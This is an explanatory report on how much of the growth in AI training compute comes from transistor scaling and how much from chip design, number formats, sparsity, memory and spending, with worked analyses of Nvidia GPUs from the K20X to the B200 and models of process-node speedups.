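# How much AI compute growth depends on transistor scaling and how much on other sources

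## How growth in AI compute is measured and divided

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Transistors are the microscopic switches that do the arithmetic on a chip. The number that fits in a given area has grown far more slowly, doubling about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year.

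*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) roughly divides the growth in training compute between faster chips and the use of more chips. Training compute rose nearly 100-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023. Better manufacturing historically made ordinary processors about 100 times faster per decade, while a single AI chip, with its specialized circuits, might gain 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Developers got the rest of the increase by linking very large numbers of chips.

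The past contribution of smaller transistors to growth in training compute is often a poor estimate of how much that growth would slow if transistors stopped shrinking, perhaps in the early 2030s. This is because the sources of growth depend on one another and can partly replace one another.

### From a budget to a training run

The training compute of a model is a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × training time

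Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database, estimates the compute used for OpenAI's largest ImageGPT model. OpenAI reported that the model took roughly 2,500 "V100-days", or days of work by one V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% of that peak, 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each come to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the 30% and the kind of arithmetic behind the 125 trillion figure are assumptions.

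Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of their chips' peak performance, a fraction called utilization. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models when no better estimate is available. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data, either from other chips or from their own memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor in the same package. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that memory bandwidth doubles about every four years and processing speed every 2.3 years. Because memory improves more slowly, utilization can fall as peak performance rises.

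Money enters through the number of chips:

number of chips = spending on chips ÷ price per chip

Epoch AI found that Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), and that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Since the H100 also costs six times as much, it is about a hundred times as fast, but a buyer with a fixed budget gets only seventeen times as much computation. Economists of AI therefore often prefer price-performance, the peak operations per second per dollar of chip price, to the speed of a chip.

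Spending here means the purchase of chips, which is narrower than the cost of a training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also counts energy and staff, and spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its working life. Chips were still among the largest expenses.

### Inside the chip

Peak speed is itself a product:

peak FLOP/s per chip = silicon area × transistor density × operations per transistor per cycle × clock speed

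Area means the area of the die, one continuous piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the total area of the dies if the package holds several. A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, the reticle limit, so a much larger chip needs several dies. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. It depends mainly on the process node, a generation of chip manufacturing with a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". Each new node used to cut linear dimensions by about 30%, which doubled the density, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. The numbers in node names have kept falling, but they no longer match any physical dimension. Dimensional scaling means physically shrinking the transistors and the wires between them, and a plateau is the point after which this adds little or no density.

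The H100 shows how the factors fit together. Nvidia (2024) lists 80 billion transistors in its datasheet, and Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 specs*, from a computing vendor, gives a die of 814 square millimetres. That makes 98 million transistors per square millimetre. The clock runs at up to 1.78 billion cycles a second, according to *H100 white paper*, a set of notes on Nvidia's own document. Dividing the chip's peak speeds by its transistors and its clock leaves the remaining factor:

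| Arithmetic on the H100 | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Operations per million transistors per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | 67 | 0.5 |
| TF32, matrix units | 495 | 3.5 |
| FP16, matrix units | 990 | 7 |
| FP8, matrix units | 1,979 | 14 |

All four rows describe the same chip, and the differences come from number formats and matrix units. A number format defines how many bits store each number and how the chip uses them. FP32 has 32 bits, FP16 has 16 and FP8 has 8. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, as the last three rows suggest. A matrix unit is circuitry that multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction, which avoids much of the fetching and storing. Nvidia calls its version a Tensor Core.

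Even within this one factor, the contributions are hard to separate. The sevenfold increase from the first row to the second reflects both the matrix unit and the TF32 format, which uses only 19 bits. Epoch AI also cautions that Nvidia probably optimized the H100 for the shorter formats, which makes their advantage look larger than the saving in bits alone would.

These are dense speeds, which apply to ordinary data. For the matrix units, Nvidia's datasheet lists sparse speeds, which are twice as high but which the chip reaches only when half the values are zero in a fixed pattern. Comparing one chip's dense speed with another's sparse speed makes the second chip look twice as fast as it is on ordinary data.

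### Why density and speed are separate gains

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) explained how in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Dividing a transistor's voltage and every dimension by some factor κ, and multiplying the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ, lets κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Each switches κ times as fast and draws 1/κ² of the power. Power per square millimetre does not change, so the chip is no harder to cool. The team made transistors with κ = 5, and the measurements came close to the predictions.

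Under Dennard scaling, a typical new node shrank transistor dimensions by a factor κ of about 1.4. This doubled the density and made the transistors 1.4 times as fast, giving about 2.8 times as many operations per second from the same area and power.

The 1974 paper also identified the exception that later ended this scaling. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and this leakage does not shrink with the rest. It grows about tenfold with each 100-millivolt drop in the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, so leakage was not a concern for a long time. By the 90 nm node, it had begun to affect the power of the whole chip, and manufacturers largely stopped lowering the voltage.

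Power density is proportional to transistors per area, times the capacitance of each (how much charge it must move), times clock speed, times voltage squared. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives this product under Dennard scaling as κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1, where κ is the factor by which transistor dimensions shrink. If voltage stays fixed, the last term becomes 1 and the product becomes κ², so every new node would double the heat per square millimetre. If clock speed also stays fixed, the increase is only κ. From the mid-2000s designers accepted roughly this trade-off. Clock speeds stopped rising rapidly, and the extra transistors went into more processors working in parallel. Between Nvidia's V100 and H100, the transistor count nearly quadrupled, from 21.1 to 80 billion, while clock speed rose 16%.

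Manufacturers now quote gains in density, speed and power separately. TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, says its 7 nm node has three times the logic density of its 16 nm node and is up to 30% faster. Under Dennard scaling, tripling the density would have increased speed by about 73%. Customers must also choose between more speed and lower power. TSMC promises that its A14 node, planned for production in 2028, will be up to 15% faster than its N2 node at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed, with over 20% more logic density.

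Clock speed, too, depends on chip design as well as on the transistor. In the late 1980s, one clock cycle lasted as long as 60–90 delays of a standard logic gate. By 2003–2004, the National Research Council reports, designers had cut that to 12–25 by splitting the work into shorter steps. This change raised clock speed very roughly fourfold.

The four factors are linked because heat limits how much power a chip can use. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff modelled an 800-square-millimetre chip with 5 nm transistors and compared it with a small 45 nm chip. The larger chip had about 1,000 times the throughput with unlimited power, but about 300 times with a cap of 800 watts. Multiplying a density gain by an area gain can therefore overstate the speed a chip can reach with practical cooling.

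### Log shares and their limits

Because the factors multiply, ordinary percentages do not add up. If one source doubles compute and another quadruples it, compute grows 8×, a gain of 700%. The separate gains are 100% and 300%, so 300% is left over. Logarithms remove the problem. The log share of a source is the logarithm of its own growth factor divided by the logarithm of total growth:

log 2 ÷ log 8 = 1/3, and log 4 ÷ log 8 = 2/3

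If one source doubles compute and another quadruples it, the eightfold growth is three doublings, one from the first source and two from the second. Epoch AI divides growth in training compute this way among chip speed, chip count and training time. With Liang's round numbers, a hundredfold gain from manufacturing accounts for two of eight factors of ten, or a quarter of the growth. This share is very rough because the hundredfold figure describes the history of ordinary processors.

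Log shares always add to 100%, which makes them look more definite than they are. If a company doubles its chip budget and the newest chip is four times as fast at twice the price, the company buys as many chips as before and gets 4× the compute. That growth can correctly be divided into chip count and chip speed, which gives speed a 100% share, or into spending and price-performance, which gives each a 50% share.

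Nvidia's account of the H100 raises the same difficulty. The chip is three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, in ordinary FP32 arithmetic. Nvidia attributes this to twice the work per cycle in each processor block, more blocks and a faster clock, and does not list the new process node. By the specifications in the *H100 white paper*, the transistor count rose 1.5×, operations per transistor per cycle 1.7× and the clock speed 1.3×. On a log scale, these account for roughly 35%, 45% and 20% of the speedup. Much of what Nvidia describes as design needed the additional transistors.

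Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimate what a chip's transistors could deliver and credit whatever is left to specialization. For bitcoin-mining chips, performance per area rose 510×, of which better transistors account for 307× and specialization for only 1.7×, or about 92% and 8% of the growth on a log scale. The method is sensible, but the specialization figure is a remainder, so it contains every error in the transistor estimate. In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, they call specialization "almost impossible to quantify" directly, since it covers everything from circuit design to software. The two sources also overlap. According to *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026), density kept growing after voltages stalled, which gave designers many transistors to devote to specialized circuits.

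### What would have been lost

A hypothetical chip illustrates the overlap. The old version has no matrix unit. A new node doubles its transistor density, and the designers use the extra room for a large matrix unit that quadruples operations per transistor per cycle. Only a small matrix unit would have fit on the old node.

| Node | Matrix unit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 1× |
| New | None | 2× |
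| Old | Small | 2× |
| New | Large | 8× |

Density has a log share of one third. But without the new node, the chip would reach 2× instead of 8×, losing two of its three doublings. Removing the matrix unit would cause the same loss. One doubling requires both the node and the matrix unit, so an analyst can credit it to either.

These losses assume that nobody adapts. Counterfactual dependence is the growth that would have been lost if one source had been absent and everyone had adapted. Without the new node, engineers might turn to advanced packaging, which joins several dies and memory stacks so closely that they work as one chip. Two old dies with small matrix units would reach 4×, reducing the loss to one doubling. If the customer then buys twice as many of these packages, training compute is no lower than it would have been with the new node. The dependence has fallen from two thirds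 to one third to zero, while the log share of density in the original chip is still one third.

To adapt, the customer needs four old dies in place of each new one, and the silicon, electricity and money for all four. A customer who could afford only two would lose one doubling of compute.

Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If runs stop getting longer, overall growth could slow after 2027, or developers could make up the difference by training on more chips.

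## Nvidia's thousandfold gain per chip from 2012 to 2022

Nvidia released the K20X in 2012 and the H100 in 2022. Both are graphics processing units (GPUs), a kind of chip that Nvidia first built for video games and that most AI developers now use. The K20X could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 can do about 4,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, divided this gain into four factors. Bill Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and the factors are Nvidia's own estimates. The log shares follow from them:

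| Source of the gain | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16× | 40% |
| Complex instructions, mainly matrix units | 12.5× | 37% |
| Process node, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |
| Total | 1,000× | 100% |

On these figures, ten years of new process nodes supplied about an eighth of the growth. The speeds are for inference, which means running a trained model. The trend is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that the magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularized it.

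The growth came in uneven steps:

| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Gain over previous chip | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | | 28 nm, FP32 |
| M40 (2015) | 6.84 | 1.7× | Same node and format |
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16 nm, FP16 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 5.9× | Matrix units |
| Q8000 (2018) | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit integers in the matrix units |
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | 4.8× | 7 nm, sparsity |
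| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | 3.2× | 5 nm, FP8 |

The largest step, from the P100 to the V100, involved hardly any change in process node. Dally counts both as 16 nm chips. The V100's die was about a third larger, but most of the gain came from its matrix units.

### Shorter numbers and larger instructions

Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk in Singapore, counted a fourfold gain from shortening number formats from 32 bits to 16 and another fourfold gain from 16 to 8. Each halving leaves about a quarter of the work of multiplication, because a chip multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, as people do with digits in long multiplication.

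Energy measurements roughly support this. Dally's slides list figures by Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford, for circuits on a 45 nm node. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in FP32 and 1.5 in FP16. Multiplying two 8-bit integers and adding the result to a 32-bit total takes 0.3, about a fifteenth of the FP32 figure. These figures don't measure whether a model stays accurate with such short numbers.

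Matrix units also save energy by doing many multiplications per instruction. Before a chip can multiply, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it, and fetch the numbers to multiply. Dally estimates that these steps use 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU, however many multiplications the instruction performs. For an instruction that performs a single FP16 multiply-add, the arithmetic uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times as large.

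Nvidia reduced the overhead per operation by making each instruction do more arithmetic. It first added a dot-product instruction, which multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the results. The V100 then introduced a matrix instruction, which multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, but the instruction's overhead is still only 30 picojoules.

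| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead as share of total energy |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 | 95% |
| Dot product of four pairs | 6 | 83% |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 16% |

Including overhead, a multiply-add uses 31.5 picojoules on its own, 9 in a dot-product instruction and about 2.2 in an FP16 matrix instruction. This fourteenfold reduction is close to the 12.5× gain that Dally credits to complex instructions.

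A matrix instruction also needs less data. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds would need 192 input numbers, three for each. The three 4×4 matrices contain only 48, because each number in the first two takes part in four multiplications.

The energy saving matters because heat limits how much work a chip can do. If each operation takes a fourteenth of the energy, the chip can do up to fourteen times as many within the same power budget, provided it has enough multipliers. Those multipliers require transistors, which is one reason to doubt that design and process node are as separate as they appear in the first table.

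### Skipping zeros

The last factor is sparsity. Many of a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are close to zero, and developers can often set these to exactly zero and lose little accuracy. In principle, a chip could then skip the multiplications that use them, because the result is always zero.

Dally had worked on removing weights since 2015 and spent four or five years looking for hardware that could benefit from it. This was hard because removed weights leave zeros in irregular places, while fast hardware depends on numbers arriving in a regular order. One of Nvidia's experimental chips multiplied only the non-zero values and then sorted the results into place, but the sorting added a lot of overhead.

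Forcing the zeros into a pattern worked. Developers train the network as usual, then keep at most two non-zero weights in every group of four and train it a little more so that the remaining weights can compensate. The chip stores only these weights and their positions. It uses the positions to select the matching inputs, then does an ordinary multiplication of half the size.

Only a network that has gone through this procedure gets the doubling, but the last two speeds on Dally's chart include it. Slides from an earlier Dally talk, hosted by the computing society ACM, list the A100's speed as 624 trillion operations per second on dense 8-bit data and 1,248 trillion on sparse data. The H100's 4,000 trillion is also a sparse speed. On dense data, the gain is about 500-fold rather than a thousandfold.

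### Where the extra transistors went

The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors on a 561 mm² die, and the H100 has 80 billion on an 814 mm² die. The number of transistors rose elevenfold, but Dally attributes a factor of only 2.5 to the process node and lists no factor for the larger die.

Splitting the same thousandfold gain into the physical factors of peak speed gives a rather different picture:

| Factor | K20X to H100 | Log share |
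|---|---|---|
| Die area | 1.45× | 5% |
| Transistor density | 7.8× | 30% |
| Clock speed | 2.4× | 13% |
| Operations per transistor per cycle | 37× | 52% |

Density alone now has a share of 30%, more than twice what Dally gives the node. The two tables differ because they measure different things, and the arithmetic in both is correct.

Dally explained in 2026 that he had judged the node's contribution by performance per watt. By that measure, going from 28 nm to 4 nm gave about 3×, less than the 7× implied by the node names. He added that the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the dimension that matters, had shrunk by slightly less than 3×. But density depends on the square of the spacing, so nearly nine times as many transistors can fit in the same area, which agrees well with the 7.8× in the table. Dally's factor measures the energy the new node saves per operation and leaves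 out most of the extra room for transistors.

Performance in ordinary FP32 arithmetic suggests that having room for more transistors helped a lot. The H100 reaches 67 trillion FP32 operations per second, seventeen times as many as the K20X. This gain comes from more transistors, a faster clock, a larger die, a higher power budget and any improvements Nvidia made to its ordinary circuits, not from shorter numbers, matrix units or sparsity. The H100 draws 700 watts, compared with 235 for the K20X, so the gain per watt is almost sixfold.

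On the H100, dense 8-bit matrix arithmetic is about thirty times as fast as ordinary FP32, and sparsity doubles that speed. These two factors account for the rest of the gain. The thousandfold gain is then roughly 17 × 30 × 2, and the three factors contribute 41%, 49% and 10% of it on a log scale. Dally's factors for formats and instructions multiply to 200, compared with the 30 used here.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the number formats. Halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, but it only doubles the H100's peak speed. Four times as many multipliers might fit in the same space, but the wires and registers that feed them can carry only twice as many numbers. Two halvings therefore raise speed 4× and cut the energy of a multiplication about 16×, and Dally's breakdown of the gain uses the 16× figure.

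Dally's later figures contain a similar discrepancy. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, Nvidia's next flagship, which is 5,000 times as fast as the K20X but only 1,250 times as efficient. The new factors are 32× for formats, 12.5× for instructions, 3× for the node, 2× for sparsity and 2× for die size, since the B200 joins two large dies. The node still accounts for 13% of the speedup on a log scale. But if every factor except die size is a gain in efficiency, efficiency should have risen 2,400-fold, nearly twice the 1,250-fold gain given on the same slide. At least one of the factors is too large or partly reflects the higher power budget.

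Design accounts for about half or more of the gain in every version, contrary to the older view that smaller transistors produced nearly all of it. But the 13% is best read as the share that came from the node's energy savings, and it is a poor guide to what Nvidia would have lost by staying at 28 nm. At the K20X's density, a die as large as the H100's would hold about 10 billion transistors instead of 80 billion. With the H100's clock speed and work per transistor, it would be about 130 times as fast as the K20X, which is an eighth of the actual gain.

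### Peak speed and useful speed

These figures are peaks, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. The K20X could read 250 billion bytes per second from its memory, and the H100 can read about 3.4 trillion, about 14 times as many. Shorter numbers help here too. An 8-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one, so the quantity of numbers a chip can read per second rose about 54-fold, which is still far less than a thousandfold.

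How much this matters depends on the task. A language model reads a user's prompt all at once, so the chip can use each weight many times after fetching it. But the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a single user, Dally explained, the chip must read every weight for every token and uses each in only one multiplication. Memory speed then limits the chip, and most of the H100's arithmetic units sit idle. Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all, but each user may then wait longer for an answer. One of the most common kinds of inference therefore gained much less than Dally's inference chart suggests.

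Training resembles reading a prompt and comes closer to peak speed, but how close also depends on software. On MLPerf, an independent set of benchmarks, the H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first results two and a half years earlier. Over that period, better software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maxima came from similar tests, the change of chip accounted for a speedup of about 2.7×, a little less than the 3.2× rise in peak speed. Comparing benchmark results from different years can easily overstate hardware gains by including software improvements.

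### The rising price of the best chip

Dally's chart covers seven chips and changes number formats along the way. A broader study from MIT, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), gathered data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. It fitted an exponential curve to each measure to estimate its yearly growth rate. It also fitted separate curves to the best GPU of each year, chosen from those with a published price by average peak speed in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

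The MIT team calculated growth separately for each number format, and their main criticism of Huang's law is that it mixes formats. The version Nvidia presented in 2024 runs from the P100's 19 trillion operations per second in FP16 to the B200's 20,000 trillion in sparse FP4, a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. The team object that a 4-bit operation is less useful than a 16-bit one and that the number of bits cannot keep falling. The highest growth rate they found was 73% a year, for FP16 with sparsity.

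Converting the B200's figure to dense FP16 means halving it three times, once for sparsity and twice for the shorter number format. This reduces the thousandfold gain to about 130-fold, or 84% a year.

| Yearly growth | Best GPU of each year | All 102 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, dense | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Release price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power | 8.6% | 4.6% |

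Even 68.7% a year may overstate future growth. Nvidia's chips had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the trend uses FP32 speeds for the earlier years. This is a fair way to measure past growth, because a developer who wanted 16-bit arithmetic in 2012 had to run it on 32-bit hardware. But the trend therefore includes one halving of the bits and the arrival of matrix units, which together raised speed by roughly a factor of ten within about two years. Without that tenfold gain, the growth rate over the 18 years would be about 48% a year.

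Epoch AI had found growth of only 36% a year for FP16. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Epoch AI's wider range of chips, including many that few developers use, and partly to its separate trends for ordinary and matrix arithmetic. They prefer a single trend because both kinds of circuit compete for the same space on the die. Their approach seems better for measuring past growth, though Epoch AI's might still suit someone who wants to know how fast chips improve between inventions.

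The figure for price deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the best chip becomes 68.7% faster each year and 22.7% more expensive, the growth in price equals 39% of the growth in speed on a log scale:

log 1.227 ÷ log 1.687 = 0.39

Splitting growth into "better chips" and "more chips" would count this extra spending as better chips. With a fixed budget, the developer's computing power would grow by 37% a year. Epoch AI's prices for the P100 and the H100, which rose sixfold for about a hundredfold gain in speed, also give 39%.

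The estimate is less exact than this agreement makes it look. Nvidia does not usually publish prices for its best chips, large customers negotiate their own, and the MIT team had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of its per-dollar analysis. The team also did not adjust prices for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year over the period, so the share is nearer 34% after adjustment. Across all 102 GPUs, the share is 29%, because the price of a typical datacenter GPU rose more slowly than the price of the best one.

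It is also unclear how much speed the extra money bought. Some of it paid for larger dies and HBM, and some went to Nvidia's profits. If Nvidia had kept its margins constant, the price would have risen less and the chips would have been just as fast. So the 39% measures how much spending rose alongside speed and doesn't show that spending caused 39% of the gain.

Power draw also grew, by 8.6% a year, which equals about 16% of the gain in speed and is a smaller share than that for price. The two shares overlap because a larger die both costs more and draws more power, so adding them together would double-count.

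The chip speeds the team uses are also peak speeds. Nvidia calculates them at the boost clock, a clock speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. The team also says little about which changes inside the chip produced the growth, because Nvidia does not publish the chip layout details needed to identify them.

### Whether design gains can repeat

Even if design supplied half or more of the thousandfold gain, a plateau in transistor density could limit further gains from design. In 2019, Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted that specialized chips would hit an "accelerator wall" soon after transistors stopped improving, because there are only so many good ways to arrange a given computation on a given number of transistors.

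Their method attributes to specialization any gain that doesn't come from better transistors. They used datasheets for 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how many transistors a chip has, given its area and node, and how many it can run at once within its power budget. They combined these estimates with published figures for the speed and energy use of transistors on each node to predict how much faster a new chip should be than an old one if both designs were equally good. They divided the actual gain by the predicted gain and called the result the chip specialization return. A return of 1 means that the new design uses its transistors no better than the old one did.

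| Chips | Total gain in performance | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners, per unit of area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest |
| Graphics chips, 65 nm to 16 nm | about 16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Programmable chips running AlexNet | about 24× | up to 6× |

The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, but slightly lower performance per transistor. The pattern was similar for graphics chips, where frame rates in popular games rose four- to sixfold over six years, almost entirely because of better transistors. The first designs on a new node often got less performance from each transistor than the last designs on the old one, but later designs caught up as engineers learned to use the new node.

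In Bitcoin mining, most of the gain from specialized chip design came from switching to new types of chip, and later generations of dedicated mining chips added little to it. Miners began with ordinary processors, moved to GPUs, then to programmable chips, and finally to chips that compute only the function mining requires. The best of these are about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the original processor.

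In a post for SIGARCH, they explained that "optimization gains are non-recurring," since a designer can remove an inefficiency only once. They also noted that the tasks best suited to a specialized chip are stable, simple and highly parallel, and that these same traits mean designers soon run out of optimizations.

Neural networks were the exception in their data, as the last row of the table shows, which they attributed to the youth of the field. They expected the return to level off. They put less emphasis on another difference, which is that a Bitcoin miner must compute its function exactly, while a neural network can tolerate numbers with fewer bits and missing weights. Designers of AI chips could therefore change the computation as well as the circuit, and Dally's factors for number formats and sparsity come from changing the computation.

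Operations per transistor per cycle crudely measures the specialization return. It removes the effects of transistor count and clock speed but ignores power limits. From the K20X to the H100, it rose 37-fold using Nvidia's headline speeds and about ninefold in dense FP16, but fell by more than a third in ordinary FP32. On this measure, Nvidia's AI chips look much like the graphics chips in the study where Nvidia introduced no new kind of arithmetic.

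The years since 2017 fit the pattern of one large jump followed by slower progress. From the V100 to the H100, dense FP16 speed rose eightfold. More transistors and a faster clock account for 4.4× of this, and design accounts for the remaining 1.8×. The B200 does about 2,500 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, 2.5 times as many as the H100, but it has 2.6 times as many transistors, so it is no faster per transistor in this format. Its fivefold headline gain over the H100 comes mostly from the second die and FP4.

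Nvidia has also made room on its chips by cutting back on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need and AI does not. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, 64-bit speed peaked with the H100, and the B300 of 2025 has very few ordinary 64-bit units. The B300 is about three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, whereas halving the number of bits would normally only double the speed. This trade makes sense for AI developers, but Nvidia can't repeat it once the 64-bit units are gone.

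Some of Dally's other sources are also nearly exhausted. Dally said in 2026 that instruction overhead is down to about 11% of the energy on current GPUs. Removing all of it would make the arithmetic only about 1.12 times as efficient, so the earlier gain of 12.5× cannot be repeated. Number formats leave more room for gains, though going from four bits to one would halve the width only twice more. Dally believes that chips can go well below four bits, and that clever coding could store some numbers in less than one bit on average. He conceded that the easy steps are over, but still saw room for "a bunch of doublings".

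As numbers get shorter, arithmetic also takes a smaller share of a chip's energy. In an experimental Nvidia chip for neural networks, arithmetic used about 47% of the energy, and memory and moving data used most of the rest. If the arithmetic used no energy at all, the chip's efficiency would not quite double, unless the same change also reduced the amount of data to move.

Dally estimated in 2024 that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could improve the efficiency of AI hardware by another factor of ten, and he expected further gains from more efficient models. He gave no date for these gains. In the MIT data, the FP16 speed per watt of the best chips grew 55% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take a little over five years.

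## What a smaller process node adds when design and area stay fixed

Dally credited new process nodes with a factor of 2.5, but Nvidia changed the node, design and die size together, so its chips don't isolate the effect of the node. That effect is better isolated in a calculation for a single design on different nodes, with die size held constant, and in a series of chips from Cerebras, which has always kept the area of its chips exactly the same.

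In *Defying Moore* (Communications of the ACM), the computer architects Michael Davies and Karthikeyan Sankaralingam calculated how much faster an AI chip of about 800 square millimetres would become if its designers moved it from 12 nm to 3 nm and filled the freed space with more of the same circuits. The traditional expectation is 8×, one doubling for each of three generations. They calculated 2.9× for typical work such as running language models.

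### One design at 12 nm and 3 nm

A new node speeds up some parts of a neural network's work far more than others. Davies and Sankaralingam sort the work into three kinds. Compute-heavy operations, mainly large matrix multiplications, go as fast as the arithmetic units allow. Bandwidth-heavy operations, such as adding two long lists of numbers, spend most of their time waiting for memory. Latency-heavy operations, such as looking up scattered entries in a table, are too small or irregular to keep either the arithmetic units or the memory busy. The formula combines them:

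speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Here r_bw, r_c and r_l are the shares of running time that the old chip spends on bandwidth-heavy, compute-heavy and latency-heavy work, and they add to 1. The factors s_bw, s_c and s_l are how many times faster the new chip does each kind of work. If a job takes one second on the old chip, the sum in brackets is its time on the new one. This is a form of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the gain for the whole.

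| Kind of work | Time on the 12 nm chip | Speedup | Time on the 3 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-heavy | 0.64 | 14.5× | 0.044 |
| Latency-heavy | 0.10 | 2.6× | 0.039 |
| Bandwidth-heavy | 0.26 | 1× | 0.260 |
| Total for a language model | 1.00 | 2.9× | 0.343 |

The 14.5× assumes that a 3 nm die has room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic units, each running at 2.165 times the clock speed. For latency-heavy work, the gain is the square root of 6.7, because the performance of ordinary processors tends to grow roughly with the square root of their area. Changing the exponent to other plausible values, from 0.25 to 1, only moves the total between 2.7× and 3.1×. Memory bandwidth stays constant because it comes from the HBM beside the die, and chipmakers could already attach HBM to 16 nm dies.

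Davies and Sankaralingam calculate a gain of only 1.45× from 7 nm to 3 nm by dividing the formula's 2.9× for 3 nm by its 2.0× for 7 nm.

They checked the formula on two real chips, Nvidia's V100 and A100. They measured how the running time of six models from the MLPerf benchmarks was divided on the V100, entered the actual increases in peak speed and memory bandwidth into the formula, and compared the predicted speedup with the measured one.

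| Model | Measured speedup, V100 to A100 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classification | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| SSD-ResNet34, object detection | 1.8× | 2.1× |
| BERT, language | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| DLRM, recommendations | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| RNN-T, speech recognition | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| U-Net, medical images | 2.1× | 2.1× |

The predictions are fairly good, and where they miss, they are too high. The worst miss, for DLRM, probably arises because Davies and Sankaralingam set the share of time spent on latency-heavy work to zero for this check, although they had found it to be 65% on the V100. The check used the real A100's speed and memory, so it supports the formula but does not test the 14.5× figure or the assumption of constant memory bandwidth.

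### How much of the 2.9× is a memory limit

On the 3 nm chip, bandwidth-heavy work takes 76% of the running time. Infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speedup only from 2.9× to 3.3×. Doubling the memory bandwidth does far more:

1 ÷ (0.26/2 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 4.7

| Speed relative to the 12 nm chip | Memory bandwidth unchanged | Memory bandwidth doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1× | 1.15× |
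| 3 nm | 2.9× | 4.7× |

The 2.9× figure therefore reflects slow memory as much as the node. With faster memory, moving to 3 nm gives a 4.1× gain (4.7 ÷ 1.15). Holding memory constant is a reasonable way to isolate the node's effect, but chipmakers also improve memory between generations. The A100 had about 1.7 times the V100's memory bandwidth, and HBM has kept improving since.

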